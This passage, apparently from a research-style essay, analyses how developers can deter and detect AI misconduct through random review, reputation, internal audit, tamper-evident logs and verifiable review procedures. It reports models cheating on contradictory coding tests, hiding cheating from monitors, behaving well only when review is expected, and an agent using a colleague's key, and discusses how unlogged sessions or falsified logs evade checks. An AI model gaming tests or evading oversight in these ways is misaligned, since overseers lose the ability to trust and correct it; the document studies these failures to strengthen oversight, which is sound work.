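The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell which transcripts the developer will review. If it could, the model would behave in the 40% that the developer reads and misbehave in the other 60%. The developer would find nothing and lose 60 per transcript in damage instead of 2. The developer can safely publish the review rate, but must keep the selection secret until the model has acted.

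The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examine this condition in a 2026 working paper on AI agents that can conceal what they do. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) summarises their result as showing that random oversight deters an agent that maximises its own payoff only if the agent cannot learn the draw before it acts. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* reports that, for infrequent random audits to deter every type of agent in the model, evidence of the violation must also survive attempts to hide it, and the developer must be able to build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective.

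Gans and Holden also find that a higher audit rate stops some violations but gives the agents that still violate a stronger reason to hide what they did, according to Market Business News. The detection rate d is constant in the one-round game, but in theirs it can fall as the review rate p rises. If a developer raised p from 40% to 60%, and concealment cut d from 0.5 to 0.3, its chance of catching a violation would drop from 20% to 18%. Fewer alerts after such a change could mean less misconduct or better-hidden misconduct. Gans and Holden do not test the concealment effect on deployed agents, so it remains a theoretical prediction.

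Other work on AI oversight also recommends random selection. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes managing agents through budgets, bonuses and audits, and it randomises the audits because an agent that can game predictable ones is effectively unaudited. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) allows audits triggered by suspicious events but recommends adding random ones, so that agents don't learn to behave only when they expect scrutiny. The same concern applies to the common practice of running a light check on all traffic and closely reading only what it flags, since a model that had learned what triggers the check could avoid close reading altogether.

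The threshold p* also applies separately to each kind of work the model can tell apart, so an average review rate of 40% across the company would not deter misconduct in a category the developer never reads. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of how the US tax authority picks returns to audit, notes that taxpayers might likewise stop complying if they know nobody will audit them.

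### Does a model respond to penalties?

Even for people, existing findings on whether audits deter are mixed, according to the tax study, which adds that little is known about whether taxpayers have any idea of the audit rate. With a language model, it isn't obvious what f is. The developer can retrain the model, suspend it or narrow its permissions, but these are losses to the model only if its behaviour depends in some way on avoiding them.

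The game also applies to a model that has no such motive and never thinks about reviews. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. If the developer accidentally rewards misconduct that it misses and penalises misconduct that a review catches, the average training signal for misconduct is g − pd(g + f), the same expression as before, and training suppresses the behaviour once p passes p*. This works only where reviews feed back into training, and that training can also teach a model to hide misconduct rather than avoid it. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, cite earlier research in which models learned to hide cheating from monitors that read their reasoning.

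After training, deterrence depends on the model responding to the prospect of a review. Ozer and Nti tested this by giving five models 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, so that no honest solution could pass every test. In half of the 600 runs, the instructions added that a human auditor would review every file change. The notice lowered the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, but the result was not statistically significant after the correction they had registered in advance.

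The average doesn't show how much the models differed. Two Claude models never cheated, with or without the notice. In an exploratory breakdown, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without the notice and 75% with it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus barely changed. The researchers later added two more models. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the notice and 26 of 60 with it, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run with or without it.

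The notice raised p to 1 but did not mention f, so it is a weak test of deterrence, and it is somewhat surprising that any model responded. The models may have been responding to something other than a threat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found in a related experiment that telling agents a human auditor reviewed their chat doubled the number of posts about their own tasks. Many of those posts reported the faulty test, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to inform. Cheating also fell slightly, though that comparison was exploratory.

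Ozer and Nti got much better results from a different change, a sentence telling the models that the specification took priority, that they should leave the contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. With this sentence added, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. The most likely explanation is that the models no longer had to choose between cheating and failing the task, which in the game means a smaller g. In Gans and Holden's model, too, giving an agent credit for stopping at an impossible task makes a violation less attractive. If g fell from 1 to 0.25 in the running example, p* would fall from 40% to about 12%.

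A model that does respond to reviews will respond to what it believes the review rate is, which may differ from the actual rate. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the July attack on Hugging Face as a game among many agents. It concludes that the possibility of detection loses its deterrent effect unless agents sometimes see detection happen, because agents that watch others attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk. This is an inference from a game-theoretic model of one incident. If it is right, a developer that catches misconduct and tells nobody loses part of the deterrent effect.

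Delay also weakens deterrence. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) considers a developer that reviews an agent's work in blocks of n tasks and restricts the agent if any task produces a warning signal. In one of its examples, each task has a 40% chance of producing a signal, and the rule deters gains up to δⁿ(1 − 0.6ⁿ)L, where L is the agent's loss from the restriction and δ is the weight of a loss one period later relative to a loss now. Longer blocks give more evidence but postpone the restriction. When δ is 0.9, blocks of three tasks deter the largest gain, about 0.57L, compared with 0.36L for single tasks.

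*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a developer that cannot punish its model but can test it on simulated tasks, which the model cannot tell from the real one, before deciding whether to deploy it. A misaligned model gains from misbehaving in the real task, but misbehaving in a test may prevent its deployment. It therefore either reveals itself in testing or behaves well some of the time after deployment. Commitment matters here too. Without it, the developer can still screen out misaligned models but cannot get as much good behaviour from those it deploys. If the model remembers its past tests and the developer can only randomise how many it runs, testing without commitment does not help the developer at all.

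### Reviewing in order to correct

Suppose, finally, that the model does not respond to reviews, so its misconduct rate q is fixed. A review is then worthwhile only when qdv exceeds c. With the earlier numbers, the break-even rate is again 2%. If the model misbehaves in 5% of transcripts, a review saves 2.5 on average and costs 1, so the developer should read every transcript. If it misbehaves in 1%, a review saves only 0.5 on average, so the developer should apparently read none.

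That second conclusion is premature because it counts only the damage the reviewer prevents in the transcript being read. A developer can usually use what it finds to correct the model or its instructions, as OpenAI did after the failures of its long-running model. Suppose that misconduct appears in one transcript in a thousand, or 100 in the quarter. A developer that read everything from the first day would expect to need about 2,000 reviews, costing 2,000, to catch its first case. If it could then fix the fault, it would prevent nearly all of the remaining cases, which would otherwise cause about 9,800 in damage.

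Google DeepMind observed that most flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, which suggests that much of the present value of monitoring comes from correction. For that purpose, secrecy and penalties don't matter, and the developer should start with the transcripts most likely to contain harmful misconduct, because a random sample wastes effort on harmless ones.

But a developer cannot be sure which kind of model it has, and targeted review is the weaker policy against a model that anticipates it. Reviewing a random 40% of transcripts costs 0.4 per transcript, which is wasted if the model would never have misbehaved. Without any reviews, a model that responds to incentives would misbehave at every opportunity, losing the developer 100 each time. If every transcript offers an opportunity, random review is worthwhile when the chance of having such a model is above 0.4%. If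 only one transcript in a hundred does, that chance has to be above 40%, unless the developer can identify the risky transcripts in advance and apply the 40% rate only to those.

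## Giving the developer a reason to keep reviewing: repeated games and reputation

In the one-round game, a developer could secretly stop reviewing without losing anything. But a real developer will want the same customers and regulators to believe it next quarter too. That can give it a reason to keep reviewing, if outsiders have some chance of finding out when it stops.

To work out how large that chance has to be, we can treat the developer as the party under inspection. Each quarter, it either reviews its models' logs, which costs c, or lapses. It earns b each quarter that outsiders trust it. Outsiders learn of a lapse with probability r, the exposure chance, and then withdraw their trust for good. After that, the developer earns nothing from trust and has no reason to review. The discount factor δ is the value of a payoff next quarter relative to the same payoff now.

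The benefit b is only what the developer would lose if outsiders stopped believing its monitoring promise. For example, a bank might narrow its agent's permissions, or a regulator might send in inspectors. This loss is much smaller than the company's revenue, because many customers would keep buying the model regardless.

### How large the exposure chance must be

A developer that always reviews earns b − c every quarter. Added up with discounting, this is worth:

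H = (b − c)/(1 − δ)

A lapse gains the developer c now and, with probability r, costs it H from next quarter on. So it keeps reviewing if:

δrH ≥ c

A developer that is thinking of stopping permanently, rather than for one quarter, faces the same condition.

Suppose b = 10, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Then H is 90, and r must be at least 1/81, or about 1.2%. If b is only 2, H falls to 10 and the required r rises to 1/9, or about 11%. These numbers are invented, but when a developer has a lot to lose by breaking its promise, very little outside scrutiny may be enough to keep it honest.

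If r = 0, the left side of the condition is zero however large H is, so even a very valuable reputation doesn't make reviewing worthwhile. A company that says it has too much to lose to break its promise is only making a claim about H, so outsiders still need to ask about r.

The answer also depends on how patient the developer is, how long outsiders remember and whether they ever wrongly accuse it. Each row below changes one assumption.

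| Change | Needed r if b = 10 | Needed r if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 11% |
| One quarter's lapse can come to light in any later quarter | 0.12% per quarter | 1.2% per quarter |
| Outsiders restore trust after four quarters | 3.6% | 32% |
| δ = 0.5 | 11% | 100% |
| Outsiders falsely accuse the developer in 2% of quarters | 3.5% | 15% |

The second row is the encouraging one, because even a tiny chance of exposure each quarter adds up if old records survive and former employees can still talk. A developer that deletes its review records after three months removes most of that accumulated chance. The third row is probably closer to how customers behave, since a customer who wants the best model has a strong reason to come back. The fourth describes a developer that expects the next few quarters to settle a race with its rivals and cares little about what follows.

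### False accusations

The last row needs its own derivation. Let a be the probability that outsiders withdraw their trust in a quarter when the developer did review, and let r now be the total probability that they withdraw it after a lapse. An honest developer keeps its trust with probability 1 − a each quarter, so:

H = (b − c)/(1 − δ(1 − a))

A lapse raises the chance of losing trust from a to r, and the condition becomes:

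δ(r − a)H ≥ c

With a = 2%, the first developer's H falls from 90 to about 76. The gap between r and a must be about 1.5 percentage points, so r must be about 3.5%. False accusations therefore make honesty worth less and weaken the connection between lapsing and losing trust.

Patience doesn't solve this problem, because the required r falls only to ab/(b − c) as δ approaches 1. With a = 2%, that limit is 2.2% for the first developer and 4% for the second.

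Outsiders can easily get this wrong by punishing the events they happen to see. Suppose they drop any developer whose models cause a public incident, and that such incidents occur in 3% of quarters with reviews and 4% without. Although r is then 4%, more than three times what the first developer originally needed, it exceeds a by only one point. With a at 3%, the gap would have to be about 1.6 points to make reviewing worthwhile, so the developer would do better to stop. An email showing that nobody read the transcripts is much better evidence, because such an email rarely turns up when somebody did read them.

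Even under the best rule for withdrawing trust, an honest developer loses something to false alarms. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, use a game that economists often describe as one between a firm and its customers. The firm gets 2 per period if it makes a costly effort and customers trust it, 3 if it cheats trusting customers, and 1 if it makes no effort and nobody trusts it. Customers see only a noisy signal of its effort. If they know that the firm is an ordinary profit-seeker, the most it can earn, even when very patient, is 2 − a/(r − a) in the notation used here, provided that r is more than twice a. With a = 2% and r = 10%, that is 1.75. Trust would raise an honest firm's payoff from 1 to 2 if there were no false alarms, so false alarms remove a quarter of that gain.

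### Outsiders who are too sure

When the condition holds in the repeated game, the developer always reviews, so every accusation is false, and outsiders can work this out. They still have to withdraw their trust after an accusation, because otherwise the developer would lose nothing by failing to review. Real customers may not do this, since one who is confident in the developer and likes the product will probably accept the developer's explanation.

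Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found a similar problem in games where one player moves first. The first player normally gains by committing to an action, but even slight noise in how the second player observes that action eliminates the advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain why. If the second player is certain what the first has done, they will dismiss any contrary signal as an error, so the first player can do something else without consequence. Similarly, if outsiders were certain that a developer reviewed its logs, they would dismiss a leak suggesting otherwise, and the developer could safely stop reviewing them.

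Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ruling out random strategies. With those allowed, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium that preserves nearly all of the first mover's advantage when the noise is small. In this equilibrium, for the version of the game that Huck and Müller use, the first mover departs from the committed action 1% of the time if the signal is wrong 1% of the time. Those rare departures give the second player a reason to use the signal, much as a little misconduct kept the developer reviewing in the one-round game.

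Huck and Müller also tested this on students, with 20 pairs at each noise level. When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, the number of first movers choosing the committed action rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10% errors, it rose from 7 to 14. So people seem to respond to imperfect signals, and first movers learn to count on this. But the second players found out after each round what the first player had really done, and outsiders who trust an AI developer may never find out what it did.

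Customers may also not bother to read what the developer publishes. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first mover's action leaves both players with the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. A customer who already believes the promise has no reason to spend two days reading a risk report, and if every customer reasons this way, publishing the report changes nothing. This argument is weaker if even a few people, such as journalists or rivals, read such reports for other reasons.

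### A reputation for reviewing

So far, outsiders have known that the developer reviews only when it benefits from doing so. Reputation models add a small chance that the developer is a "commitment type", which here means one that always reviews, even when it doesn't benefit. An ordinary developer can then gain by imitating that type.

Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, show how this works in the firm-and-customer game when customers can see the firm's past efforts. A customer holds back only if they think the chance of effort is at most a half. If the firm makes the effort anyway, the next customer's belief that it is the commitment type at least doubles. Six such periods raise that belief from 1% to at least 64%, and customers begin to trust the firm. A patient firm will accept six poor periods in exchange for years of trust.

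Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the result to noisy observation. If opponents can statistically identify a player's strategy from the outcomes they observe, a sufficiently patient player can expect nearly the payoff it would get by publicly binding itself to the best possible strategy.

This is the most encouraging theorem for a developer that wants to be believed, but log monitoring may well fail its main condition, which is that outsiders can identify the developer's strategy. To do that, they need to see different patterns depending on whether the developer reviews its logs. A quarterly statement that there were no serious alerts can look the same either way, and ten years of such statements would then be no better evidence than one. In the repeated game, this is the case where r equals a, and the developer stops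 reviewing.

Outsiders see some of what a developer does, such as announcing that it has suspended a model, but not the alerts that led to it. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, study this kind of situation using a defender who may or may not detect an attack and then decides whether to fight. Potential attackers know how often the defender fought but not whether it was responding to anything. A defender who fights after every detected attack could therefore look the same as one who fights at random, even though only the first defender's strategy deters attacks.

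Luo and Wolitzky find that a patient defender can still build the right reputation if fighting hurts it less after a detected attack than in quiet times. If fighting hurts it more after a detected attack, the defender does about as badly as possible whenever attackers think it unlikely to be the commitment type. Similarly, an AI developer's public suspension of a model is good evidence of working monitoring if suspending a model for show would hurt the developer more than suspending one that had set off an alarm. Suspending for show may often hurt less, because the developer can wait until the model is idle, while a genuine alert can come from the model that everyone in the company is using that week.

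There may also be no commitment type, since every developer saves money by skipping reviews. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) models sellers who all gain by cheating customers who trust them, and who differ only in how much honest effort costs them. All but the lowest-cost sellers can still benefit from customers' uncertainty about that cost. However, their best payoff is lower than it would be under binding commitment, and the model does not rule out equilibria in which customers never trust any seller.

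Reputation can also break down because outsiders expect slightly too much. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) considers customers who believe that a committed firm would produce good results a little more often than is possible. However well the firm does, its record then looks more like that of an ordinary firm, and the extra payoff from reputation disappears, even when the customers' error is tiny. Outsiders make this kind of mistake if they think a developer with proper monitoring would never have an incident. A developer that encourages this belief in its marketing makes its own good record harder to recognise.

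Even where reputation works, it may produce less reviewing than expected. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, study how often a patient player takes the promised action when opponents can see everything it has done. In the firm-and-customer game, their formula gives a minimum of one third. In some equilibria the firm makes the effort in only about a third of periods and still earns the full benefit of its reputation, because customers will trust a firm that they expect to make the effort half the time. So outsiders who would accept a developer that probably reviews its logs may get one that reviews them only some of the time.

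### How a good reputation wears out

A developer's reputation for reviewing logs when there is nothing to find also doesn't last if outsiders can check it only imperfectly. Such reviewing would not be an equilibrium in a single round, and Cripps and colleagues prove that nobody can permanently keep a reputation for behaviour of that kind when observation is noisy.

The reason is that a bad sign lowers trust less when trust is already high. Suppose that damaging rumours surface in 2% of quarters if the developer reviews and 10% if it doesn't, and that a developer that isn't the commitment type never reviews. If outsiders were 50% sure that they faced the commitment type, one rumour would cut this to about 17%. If they were 99% sure, they would still be about 95% sure after the rumour. A well-regarded developer can therefore skip a quarter, and then perhaps another, without losing much trust.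 In the long run, though, these lapses add up in the record, and outsiders learn that the developer isn't the commitment type.

This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result. They hold the starting belief fixed and ask what a very patient player can earn over the whole game, while Cripps and colleagues hold patience fixed and ask what happens eventually, possibly after a long time. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if new doubts about the player keep arising, for instance because the player's type can change. At an AI developer, a new chief executive or the departure of the head of safety might raise such doubts. Outsiders should check again after these changes, and shouldn't give the developer much credit for a record that other people built.

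Most outsiders won't have the full record. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) considers customers who see only a seller's most recent actions, along with what all earlier customers chose. Trust can then build so slowly that even a patient seller gets little from honesty, and this can still happen if customers see a longer but fixed number of past periods. Inspecting a small fraction of products at random and certifying the good ones does help, as long as the seller cannot forge a certificate or put it on a bad product. Telling customers only about the bad products doesn't help.

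This suggests that a regulator who publishes only lapses gives developers too weak an incentive to keep reviewing. The incentive would be stronger if an assessor confirmed, in a few random quarters, that the promised reviews took place, and if a developer that skipped them could never get the same confirmation, though that second condition is hard to meet.

### Handing the reviews to a separate unit

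In the games so far, whoever decides whether to review also pays for it. A developer could instead delegate reviewing to a unit with different rewards. In the one-round game, misconduct settled at 2% when each catch was worth 100 to the developer. A unit that received a bonus worth 1,000 per catch would keep reviewing until misconduct fell to 0.2%.

The unit would still need some misconduct to catch. Paying it for each transcript it reads would reward skimming, but planted examples would give it something to find. The 300 in the draft promise make up 0.3% of the hypothetical developer's 100,000 transcripts. If the unit catches 90% of the planted examples it reads, each transcript has a 0.27% chance of yielding one. A bonus of about 370 times the cost of a review would then make every transcript worth reading, even if the model never misbehaved. Bonuses would total about 100,000 times the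 cost of a review, the same as the cost of reading everything. This works only if the unit can't tell planted examples from real transcripts and somebody outside the unit plants them.

Management can cancel the bonus, cut the budget or replace the head of the unit. Delegation binds a developer only if undoing it is harder, or easier to notice, than skipping a review. Outsiders are more likely to find out that the head of monitoring has left than that transcripts went unread, especially if the developer has promised to announce the departure. At the same developer, the chance of exposure could be 50% for dismantling the unit and close to zero for quietly skipping a quarter's reviews.

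The unit might also collude with management. The first developer in the repeated game loses 81 if a lapse is exposed. If the only person who knows about the lapse would get a reward worth 10 for reporting it, any bribe worth between 10 and 81, such as a promotion, leaves both sides better off. If nine people know independently and each would get the same reward, bribing them all would take at least 90, and the developer is better off not lapsing. This is a reason to have several people read the evidence, provided they don't all want the same thing already. Employees who hold company shares might keep quiet without a bribe, because reporting the lapse would lower the value of their shares.

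A unit that is paid for what it catches might also exaggerate its findings. If its false alarms reached outsiders as accusations, they would raise *a*, so someone else should decide which findings are correct.

### Internal audit

Companies already have a standard form for a unit like this, called internal audit, which examines the organisation's controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace the discipline back to the 1930s and note that it is now normal in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. They credit Schuett with being among the first, in 2024, to argue for it at AI developers. Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information, which few outsiders get.

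Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Log monitoring is one of the systems around the model. An auditor would test whether the logs capture the relevant activity and whether monitoring works in live use rather than in a demonstration. This is more practical than auditing the model itself because ordinary IT and security auditors have many of the right skills, and logging systems change more slowly than models.

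The auditors should not also do the reviewing, because they would then be checking their own work. A sensible arrangement might be for the monitoring unit to read transcripts for the safety team, while the auditors sample the unit's records and reread some of the cases it dismissed.

Choosing who employs the auditors is harder. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets, but its members depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm is more independent but creates more security risk. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an in-house chief audit executive with outside specialists. The specialists make collusion harder because they answer to their own employers. But the managers they audit could pressure them by threatening not to renew their contract, so the board should make that decision.

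How often to audit depends on how much the developer values trust. Suppose it can stop reviewing the day after an annual audit and save four quarters of costs before the next one. To deter this when b = 10, the audit has to expose it with a probability of about 6%, which any competent auditor with access to the records should manage. When b = 2, the required probability is about 52%. Annual audits also leave long gaps for this industry. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days, so three models might be released and replaced between audits. Quarterly or continuous audits would close the gap, but they would cause more friction with the teams whose work they interrupt.

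The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already pushes in this direction. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for assessing whether they manage systemic risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the assessing. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered companies' overall controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

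Gomez and colleagues report that Schuett's concerns include the shortage of specialist expertise and the difficulty of staying independent in a fast-moving company whose founders still run it. The second is probably more serious for monitoring, because if the chief executive dominates the board, an auditor who reports to the board is in practice reporting to the chief executive.

Even an independent board may not disclose lapses to the public. Internal audit can tell directors when a team has stopped reviewing without their knowledge, and many lapses are probably of this kind, caused by a missed setting or a busy quarter. But the directors benefit from the public's trust as much as the managers do. If the auditor reports only to the directors, they can fix the problem without disclosing it, which leaves r unchanged. To raise r, the developer would have to promise to publish the auditor's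 conclusion on monitoring every quarter, in the auditor's own words, and to announce within 14 days if the chief audit executive leaves or the board cuts the audit budget.

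## Proving that the log is complete and that the promised reviews took place

An auditor checking whether a developer did its reviews will mostly be reading records that the developer wrote. To rely on them, the auditor has to know whether anyone has altered the log, whether anything is missing from it, and whether the developer reviewed the share it promised. In the access key case, the developer could delete the line that shows the agent using the key, run the agent from a script that never logged the session, or log everything accurately but never read the transcript. Cryptography is very good at exposing the deletion but can do almost nothing about the unlogged session. It can help expose the unread transcript, but only as part of a longer procedure.

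### Showing that nobody altered the log

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect later changes and deletions. It relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint, and a developer can publish it without revealing the data. (Short or predictable entries need some random padding, or an outsider could guess the text and test the guess.)

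Take four entries from the access key transcript:

1. The engineer asks why the job is slow.
2. The agent opens an old configuration file.
3. The agent uses a colleague's key to read the folder.
4. The agent reports that it has fixed the job.

In a hash chain, each hash covers one entry together with the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

h₄ = H(h₃, entry 4)

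If someone rewrites entry 3 to remove the key, h₃ changes, and so does h₄. An outsider who already has the original h₄ will notice the change, but otherwise the developer can recalculate both hashes and present a consistent chain. So the developer has to give h₄ to someone else soon after the agent acts, or send it to a public timestamping service, which signs it along with the date.

A chain is awkward for checking a single entry, because the outsider also needs every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes the four entries separately to get a, b, c and d, then combines them in pairs:

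ab = H(a, b)

cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that entry 3 was in the log, it hands over entry 3, d and ab. The outsider hashes entry 3 to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root. The other three entries stay secret. The proof takes two extra hashes for a log of four entries and only 17 for a log of 100,000, because doubling the log adds one. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a log of this kind for AI agents, also describes "consistency proofs", which show that a longer log still begins with everything in an earlier version. A developer therefore cannot drop last month's entries unnoticed when it publishes this month's root.

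This cryptography is old and well tested. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recording system for agents, traces hash-chained timestamps back to a 1991 paper by Haber and Stornetta. It also points to Certificate Transparency, which uses Merkle trees at the scale of the internet to keep a public record of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. These methods are also fast enough to be practical. The pipeline in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) handles more than 130,000 entries a second. In *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a tool that checks each of an agent's actions against a policy and then signs and chains the record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

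An unaltered log can still be useless to an auditor if its entries say too little. Nian and colleagues propose five criteria for whether someone can audit an agent after the fact:

| Criterion | What the auditor has to establish | In the access key case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Which folder it read, and with which key |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, refusals and approvals | Whether the system had already refused it access |
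| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a stated rule | Who owns the key, and who may use it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused the action | The engineer, the main agent or a sub-agent |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Whether anyone could have edited the entry |

They grade integrity on four levels, from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed ones. Even a log with a perfect integrity grade can lack a necessary field. If it doesn't record who owns each key, nobody can tell whether the agent broke a rule against using other people's keys. They also suggest that developers publish an "Auditability Card" with one question for each criterion and a sixth about what happens when logs go missing. The criteria make a useful checklist, but they have little track record. The supporting evidence comes from the team's own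 tools and open-source software, and the team has not yet carried out a full audit against all five.

### Finding what the log left out

If the agent's software never wrote entry 3, the developer can hash the other three entries and publish the root, and every later check will succeed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

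*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no improvement in cryptography can show that a log is complete. Suppose every action in one month complied with the rules, and a second month was identical except for one violation that nobody recorded. The auditor sees the same records for both months and has to reach the same verdict. "Every action complied" would be wrong for the second month, so a careful auditor cannot give that verdict for either. To tell the months apart, the auditor needs a record that the audited party doesn't write and that would have been different in the second month.

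*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on working software. The researchers took a coding agent's scaffold, which also writes the agent's log, and made it falsify entries as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The scaffold's own hash chain passed verification all 28 times. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the scaffold, recording its traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They checked the log against this ledger for anything omitted or invented, and found all 28 falsifications. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

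A log can be incomplete even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, left the model's tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 unmodified runs, yet the logs looked complete. When the model sent several calls at once, for example, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second account. The best AI reader in the study detected only 49% of altered logs, wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones, and could not tell when a reply was missing. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

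Their method has an important weakness here, because whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it. They addressed this by asking the model's provider for its own copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. An AI developer that uses its own model internally cannot do the same, because it runs the scaffold, keeps the ledger and is also the provider. A ledger kept by a separate team would still reveal software faults and a monitoring team that skips some of its work, but not a decision by senior management to falsify both accounts.

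To check that the log is complete, outsiders need totals from another organisation, most obviously the bill for computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a cloud provider bills the hypothetical developer for 50,000 chip-hours in a quarter, and its 100,000 logged transcripts account for 46,000. The missing 8% could be idle time, crashed jobs, repeated calculations or unlogged agents. If the gap normally varies between 5% and 8%, this one is no cause for alarm, but the three-point range equals 1,500 chip-hours, enough to hide about 3,300 transcripts of average size.

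Compute accounting is therefore much better suited to its original purpose, detecting a secret training run that needs enormous amounts of computing, than to finding one forty-minute session. A developer that owns its chips also gets no bill for using them. For that case, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating the total from power meters and other sensors, but says this approach still has unsolved technical problems.

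An auditor can match network records item by item, which makes omissions harder to hide. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to an auditor, who could later demand the data behind any of them. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would let the developer see exactly what the auditor receives. The design is for arms-control-style agreements, and nobody has built it yet, although the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. The taps would have recorded traffic from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, if those agents were running behind them. In the access key case they would probably have recorded nothing useful, since the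 agent read an internal folder and the traffic may never have left the building.

The log may be correct even when another record disagrees with it. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a company's mail gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed and hash-chained log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would call the fourth email "undecidable" until another record, such as an identifier for the program that sent it, shows what happened. A mismatch should therefore start an investigation rather than count as proof of a lapse. But a developer could benefit from leaving mismatches unresolved, so the promise should set a deadline for explaining them and define any unexplained gap above a stated size as a lapse in itself.

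### Proving that the reviews took place

Even with a complete log, the developer could skip the reviews and invent the results. The procedure below would make this hard to do undetected. In this example, the developer has promised to review a random 40% of transcripts and runs the procedure every hour.

1. **Publish the log's fingerprint.** The developer puts the hour's transcripts into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, along with the number of transcripts. It can no longer add, drop or change one without detection.
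2. **Draw public randomness.** A few minutes later, the developer takes the next value from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a fixed schedule. The US standards agency NIST runs one.
3. **Let the draw select the transcripts.** The developer hashes the beacon's value together with each transcript's number, and reviews every transcript whose result falls in the lowest 40% of the range. Anyone can repeat the calculation.
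4. **Record the verdicts.** For each selected transcript, the developer records which version of the monitor read it, the score and explanation it gave, the time, and any decision by a person. It publishes a second root, covering all the verdicts, before a deadline.
5. **Let an outsider reopen a sample.** A second public draw picks some of the supposedly reviewed transcripts. The developer gives an assessor those transcripts, their verdicts and the proofs that both were in the published trees. The assessor checks the hashes and runs the monitor again.

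The first draw must come after the first root. Otherwise, the developer could give an embarrassing transcript a number that the draw had passed over. This order also keeps the selection secret from the model until it has acted, which is necessary for random review to deter anything. The assessor's sample must stay unknown until after the second root, or the developer could review only the few transcripts that the assessor was about to open.

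Anyone can type "no problem found" without reading a transcript, so the verdict has to contain something that is hard to fake. The monitor's full written explanation might be enough. If the assessor runs the same version of the monitor with the same settings and gets the same explanation, somebody almost certainly ran it before the deadline, and a developer that has already run the monitor has saved no work by lying. But AI models don't always give identical output for identical input, and Cankaya and colleagues leave exact replay for others to solve. The assessor would have to accept close matches, which makes faking easier. Reviews by people are even harder to confirm, since the assessor has only their notes and the times they recorded. A review that did take place may also have been done badly, which seeded tests would have to check.

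A developer that promises to have monitors read 99% of all transcripts can skip the first draw or use it to choose which transcripts people read. In step 4, it should list the 1% that it left unread. The assessor then samples only from transcripts that the developer claims to have reviewed, and finding even one that was skipped shows that the claim was false.

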